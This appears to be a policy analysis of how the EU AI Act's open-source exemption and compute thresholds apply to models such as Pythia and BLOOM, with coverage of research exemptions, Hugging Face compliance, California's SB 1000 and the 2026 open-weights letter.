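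The Commission also explains which licences qualify for the exemptions. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses or for companies with more than a certain number of users. Developers may verify the identity of downloaders for safety reasons. They may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups.

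The final guidelines are more generous on monetisation than a literal reading of Recital 103, which would take the exemption away from any developer who sells technical support for a model. The AI Office's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), followed that reading and required associated services to be free as well. The final guidelines allow paid support and premium versions if customers can use the open model without them. This protects a common business model among open-source companies, which give away the software and sell help with it. A developer still loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, by selling support that users need to make the model work, or by offering the model only on its own website and charging for access or showing paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data in exchange for access has the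 same effect, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure.

### Pythia and BLOOM under the compute threshold

The Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative, because a model above it may be too narrow to count, such as one that only transcribes speech, and a model below it may, in exceptional cases, be capable enough.

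For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text, counted each time the model processes them. The factor of six arises because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

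EleutherAI trained the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. BigScience trained BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion. This gives:

- Pythia: 6 × (12 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP;
- BLOOM: 6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The largest Pythia model used less than a quarter of the 10^23 FLOP threshold, so the Commission would probably not regard any model in the project as general-purpose. In April 2025, the AI Office had proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Four of the 16 Pythia models would have exceeded it and been presumed general-purpose. These were the two largest and the two with 6.9 billion parameters, which each used about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold because several models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits,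 which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The signatories had made a similar argument in 2023.

BLOOM is above the compute threshold for general-purpose AI models, but it would need about 26 times as much compute to be presumed to pose systemic risk. If its release was a commercial activity, its provider needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Because BLOOM came out before 2 August 2025, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply and does not have to retrain the model. The provider's identity is less clear because BigScience, which developed BLOOM, was a workshop rather than a company. If the coordinator is responsible, the duties could fall on Hugging Face, which hosted the workshop.

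BLOOM's exemption from the documentation duties is also uncertain. Its licence forbids several uses, including giving medical advice. The Commission might accept that ban as a proportionate safety restriction, but it would have to judge the other bans too.

EleutherAI did not have to register nearly 2,500 Pythia checkpoints, despite earlier fears that it would. The Act's public database is for high-risk systems, and the duties on general-purpose models do not include registration there. In its consultation draft, the AI Office also proposed counting everything a developer makes from one large training run as versions of a single model, which would have made Pythia 16 models.

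The final guidelines also help developers who fine-tune. A developer who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For BLOOM, that is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or training on about 122 billion more tokens. The consultation draft had set a fixed limit of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about three billion tokens for BLOOM. Few fine-tuning projects come near the final limit, and developers who exceed it have to document only their own changes.

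### Restricted models and the open-source label

Critics of the exemption worry that companies will call a model open to avoid duties while restricting what others can do with it, a practice known as open-washing. The law firm Orrick noted in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the Act does not define open source, which gives the Commission some freedom to interpret the term. In *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, a presentation for the Open Source Initiative, Jordan Maris called the exemption imprecise and accused companies of exploiting it. The Initiative has singled out Meta's Llama models.

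The guidelines address much of this criticism. The Commission's list of unacceptable licence terms includes the kind of condition that Llama 2's licence set for the very largest companies. A company also gains little from the open-source label. It avoids some documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, having to appoint a representative, but only for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which comes to at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and puts it above the threshold, so even a fully open licence would not have exempted it.

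Companies can still qualify for the exemption while keeping their training data and code private. They must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, but only a summary of its training content. Such a summary would not have been enough for the reporter who investigated Lensa. The Act gives companies that withhold their training data the same exemption as EleutherAI, which publishes its data.

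## Releasing models under the rules, August 2025 to December 2026

After the Act became law, Hugging Face began explaining it to the developers who upload models to its site. It published its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) in December 2024, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. The guide covers open general-purpose models without systemic risk, as well as chatbots, image generators and similar systems. Hugging Face told developers that many of the required practices were already common in open source, and recommended its own tools for model cards, watermarks and copyright opt-outs. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* built on this guide in April 2025.

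### The steps before an upload

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Two days later, researchers at Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation published a more detailed guide, which Hugging Face hosts on its own site. In it, Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues (2025), in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, take developers through a series of questions. Suppose a university group has trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens and wants to upload it. The group would proceed roughly as follows:

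1. It checks whether the model is general-purpose. Training took about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. This is above the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23, and the model generates text, so it probably is.
2. It checks for systemic risk. The model is far below 10^25 FLOP. A developer above that level may still argue to the Commission that the model is not unusually capable.
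3. It asks whether it is a provider at all, which depends on whether the upload is part of a commercial activity.
4. It asks whether it developed the model solely for scientific research, in which case the Act may not apply.
5. If the Act does apply, it checks whether the licence, the published information and the lack of monetisation qualify the model for the open-source exemption.
6. If they do, it adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training data, both on its website and in the repository. The guide links to the summary for SmolLM3, one of Hugging Face's own models, as an example.

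A developer who has fine-tuned someone else's model must also check whether the fine-tuning used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the original developer never disclosed its training compute, the limit is one third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Most of these steps need only arithmetic or a look at the licence. The third and fourth are harder, and they matter most because a favourable answer to either leaves the group with no duties. Osborne and colleagues call the limits of commercial activity "a somewhat open question". They are more confident about research, and write that the Act adds no obligations when a developer aims "primarily" to release a model as a scientific artefact. But Article 2(6) requires research to be the "sole purpose". Their reading is also inconsistent with the guide's own example of an open model with reduced duties, OLMo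 2, which a research non-profit released together with its training data. Under that reading, OLMo 2 would probably have no duties at all.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules. For now, this mainly affects models released since August 2025, because older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's transparency rules began to apply on the same day, and they may affect more of Hugging Face's users. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and generated text, images, sound and video must carry a machine-readable mark. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Open-source systems are not exempt from these rules. A developer who uploads only weights has usually published a model, not a system, but one who adds a demo page has probably published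 both.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The delay also helps developers who release high-risk systems under open licences, since the Act's open-source exemption does not cover those systems.

### Research uploads and commercial activity

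Wernick and Meding (2026), two researchers at the University of Tübingen, read the research exemption much more narrowly than the guide does. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that publishing a model can end the Act's protection for research.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models "developed and put into service" solely for research. Putting a system into service means using it oneself or supplying it directly to its first user, so a model that stays in the laboratory or goes to a research partner qualifies. Uploading a model to GitHub or Hugging Face makes it available to everyone. Wernick and Meding regard this as placing it on the market, which Article 2(6) does not mention. Article 2(8) separately exempts research and development, but only until the model is placed on the market, so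 the upload would end that exemption too.

Researchers may face conflicting expectations. Among leading conferences, NeurIPS encourages authors to publish their code and models, while ICML's research ethics rules require compliance with the AI Act. A group that publishes an exam-grading system with a demo might have released a high-risk system without realising it.

The main objection is that such uploads are not a commercial activity. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, defines commercial activity as supplying goods "in a business related context". Authorities judge each case by how regularly someone supplies the goods, what they are and what the supplier intends. Supplies by non-profits can count as commercial, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not. On this reading, a doctoral student who uploads one model with a thesis has not placed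 it on the market and is not a provider.

Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" must be broader in the AI Act than in ordinary product law. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and its definition of a provider includes public authorities. Many high-risk uses are in public administration, so excluding non-commercial public bodies would defeat much of the Act's purpose. They add that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity only for people who use AI systems, not for providers. They conclude that commercial activity includes professional activity, and therefore academic research.

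This reply is not fully convincing, because the Act can cover public administration without treating every professional activity as commercial. A public authority that builds a high-risk system for its own use puts it into service, which makes it a provider whether or not the activity is commercial. The broad reading would also make the word "commercial" nearly redundant.

At least some free, unmonetised releases must count as commercial under the AI Act. A general-purpose model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption only if its developer does not monetise it, and the Act expressly leaves these developers with copyright and training-data duties. If no unmonetised release were commercial, they would never be providers, and those duties would apply to nobody. Osborne and colleagues suggest that the AI Act might work like the Cyber Resilience Act, under which supplying open-source software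 that its maker does not monetise is not a commercial activity, but applying that rule to every exempt model would leave the duties without effect. Releases by companies that publish models regularly as part of their business are the most likely to count as commercial, and a student's single upload is the least likely. Releases by university groups with corporate partners are somewhere in between.

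Wernick and Meding also overstate the burden when they write that researchers would face the same requirements as Meta or Google. The developer of an openly licensed general-purpose model below the systemic-risk level has only two duties, and most academic models are too small to count as general-purpose. Researchers who publish working systems for high-risk uses face a greater risk.

A group could reduce the risk by publishing only weights, since the high-risk requirements apply to systems. It could also state that the model is for research only, which would support the claim that the release is not commercial. But a licence that limited use to research would disqualify a general-purpose model from the open-source exemption, so the group would be worse off if an authority rejected the claim.

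Wernick and Meding accept that research organisations are "an unlikely enforcement priority", but worry more that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing. They want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation, and to give research institutions the same concessions as small companies. The July 2023 signatories had also asked for clearer rules on research, but focused on real-world testing.

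### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, at the University of Passau, looked for signs that developers were responding to the Act. They collected the public repositories created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine. These included about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (applications and demos). The researchers searched the repository cards, which describe the uploads, as well as users' discussions and developers' notes on changes. Two people read each match. Many were false, often because the search term "AIA" is also the language code for Arosi.

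The researchers found 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act in a relevant way, or 0.033 per cent of about 4.2 million. They also found 41 relevant discussions and 132 notes on changes. About four-fifths of the 1,394 cards contained short statements on compliance or responsibility. Owners typically declared that they complied, passed responsibility to users or classified their own system under the Act. Few explained how they complied. In nine cards, owners claimed that the Act did not apply. One cited a threshold of 10^23 FLOP and attributed it to the Act, but the threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

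The discussions contain a rare example of the Act influencing a decision about an open model. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that it had retired both, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act and partly to simplify its range of models. The discussions were less useful for detecting violations. Fifteen alleged a breach of the Act, but one user had started ten of them, and other users reported some of those ten as spam.

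The figure of 0.033 per cent is weak evidence of non-compliance. The researchers counted only explicit mentions in English, so they would have missed a developer who published a training summary without naming the Act. They acknowledge that not mentioning the Act does not imply a breach. For most repositories there is also nothing to report, because they hold datasets, demos or models that are not general-purpose. In 2023 the signatories estimated that foundation models made up well under one per cent of the models on Hugging Face. A better test would count the general-purpose models released since August 2025 and check how many have a training summary.

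Stalnaker and colleagues, whom Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, found that only 37.8 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare a machine-readable licence. A general-purpose model without a licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption, even if its developer meant to share it freely. Some developers may therefore be relying on an exemption they do not have.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face and similar sites to check repositories automatically, much as GitHub already warns developers about insecure software dependencies. A site could tell an uploader that a model seems to need documentation and offer a template. This would be useful, particularly for missing licences, which are easy to detect automatically. It would be much harder to automate the judgment of whether a release is commercial.

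The researchers add that hosts "might also be legally exposed" when their users break the rules, but they do not identify a provision that would make a host liable. GitHub's 2022 question of whether a repository is a distributor of high-risk systems is still open.

### Licence revocation in California

California has more explicit rules for hosts. Its AI Transparency Act requires makers of generative AI to build hidden markings into the content their systems produce, so that others can identify it as AI-generated. Starting on 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment will prohibit hosting sites from knowingly offering systems that do not add these markings, TechInformed reports.

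In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, in opposing part of a further amendment, SB 1000. Under the disputed clause, a developer who knew that an identifiable licensee had modified its system so that it no longer complied would have to revoke that licensee's licence within 72 hours. The coalition objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing it.

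California law already required a license to be revoked when the licensee removed a system's ability to add the markings, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. But the law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, removed this threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The law can now apply to a small developer whose model is publicly accessible in the state.

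The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, replied sharply to the coalition's argument. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, accused the companies of using open source as a pretext to avoid work that would benefit their users. Kühn argued that permissive licences such as MIT allow a distributor to add terms, and that the GPL, which requires modified versions to stay free, already ends when someone violates it. The draft also stated that developers need not monitor licensees. Kühn considered the dispute moot because none of the widely used generative systems is free software.

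Kühn is right that "irrevocable" oversimplifies open-source licences, but the GPL does not resolve the conflict. By Kühn's account, if the law and the licence impose contradictory conditions, everyone must stop distributing the work, which is the kind of disruption the coalition feared. A developer who added a term to a permissive licence to satisfy California might lose the EU exemption, because the Commission accepts few restrictions in an open-source licence. Kühn's claim that no free systems exist fits hosted chatbots better than downloadable image models.

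In 2026 GitHub and Hugging Face recommended that California follow the EU's code of practice on transparency. According to GitHub, open-source developers do enough under the code if their documentation informs downstream users of good practice. In 2023 both companies had warned that EU rules could harm open development.

### The open-weights letter

A larger campaign was under way in Washington. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Of the six signatories of the July 2023 paper, GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI signed the letter, but Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future did not. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 signatories at its launch. By 3 August it had more than 270, according to Microsoft, including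 OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

The letter came the same week a White House official accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The letter defends this technique, known as distillation, as a normal way to improve models, but accepts targeted rules against unlawful copying. In a summary titled *Open letters about AI development*, software developer Willison (2026) saw the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from limiting open models on safety grounds.

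Some of the 2026 letter's arguments repeat those of 2023. The signatories argue that open models let smaller organisations build on advanced AI without paying to train it, and that outside scrutiny helps find faults. They also say customers will have more control over their data and depend less on one supplier. The main difference is that in 2023 the signatories accepted a baseline of duties for every foundation model, while in 2026 they asked for computing power, shared datasets and evaluation tools but proposed no duties for developers who release models. The 2026 letter gives policymakers little idea of which safeguards its signatories would support, although an open letter is naturally less detailed than a legal submission, and they were trying to prevent restrictions, not amend a bill.

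The argument about scrutiny is also weaker than in 2023, because the letter defends open weights even when the developer keeps the training data private. The earlier paper relied on Pythia and BLOOM, whose developers published their training data.

The commercial interests behind the campaign have also grown. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the letter. Nvidia, which also signed, sells the chips that organisations need to run their own models. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the company's annual revenue, as Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would remain open to everyone and that developers would not have to use Nvidia's technology, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). These interests do not make the arguments wrong. The volunteers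 who featured heavily in 2023 are now a small part of the coalition.

### Conditions on releasing the most capable models

The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This supports placing conditions on release, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can still fix it, but can't fix copies of open weights that others have downloaded. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before releasing weights than before opening an API, at least if the model could help someone cause serious harm.

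The signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. The argument is good for cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw and help to repair it. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Defenders also don't need everyone else to have the weights. A developer could first give a model to security teams and vetted researchers, then publish it once they had fixed the worst problems. This delay would preserve many of the benefits of openness, though the developer would choose who gets early access.

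Conditions that are too strict will leave a few companies in control of the most capable models, and the letter is right that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. Restrictions also achieve little when an equally capable model is already available for download, and a rule in one country cannot recall weights that a company elsewhere has published. It therefore makes sense to limit conditions to models that would add substantially to what people can already do. That would exempt nearly everything on Hugging Face, including the research models the 2023 signatories wanted to protect.

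The AI Act already takes a version of this approach by placing extra duties on models with systemic risk. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, and a developer who reaches the same capability with less compute could stay below the Act's compute threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk, but if it does so after the weights are public, the provider can no longer withdraw them.
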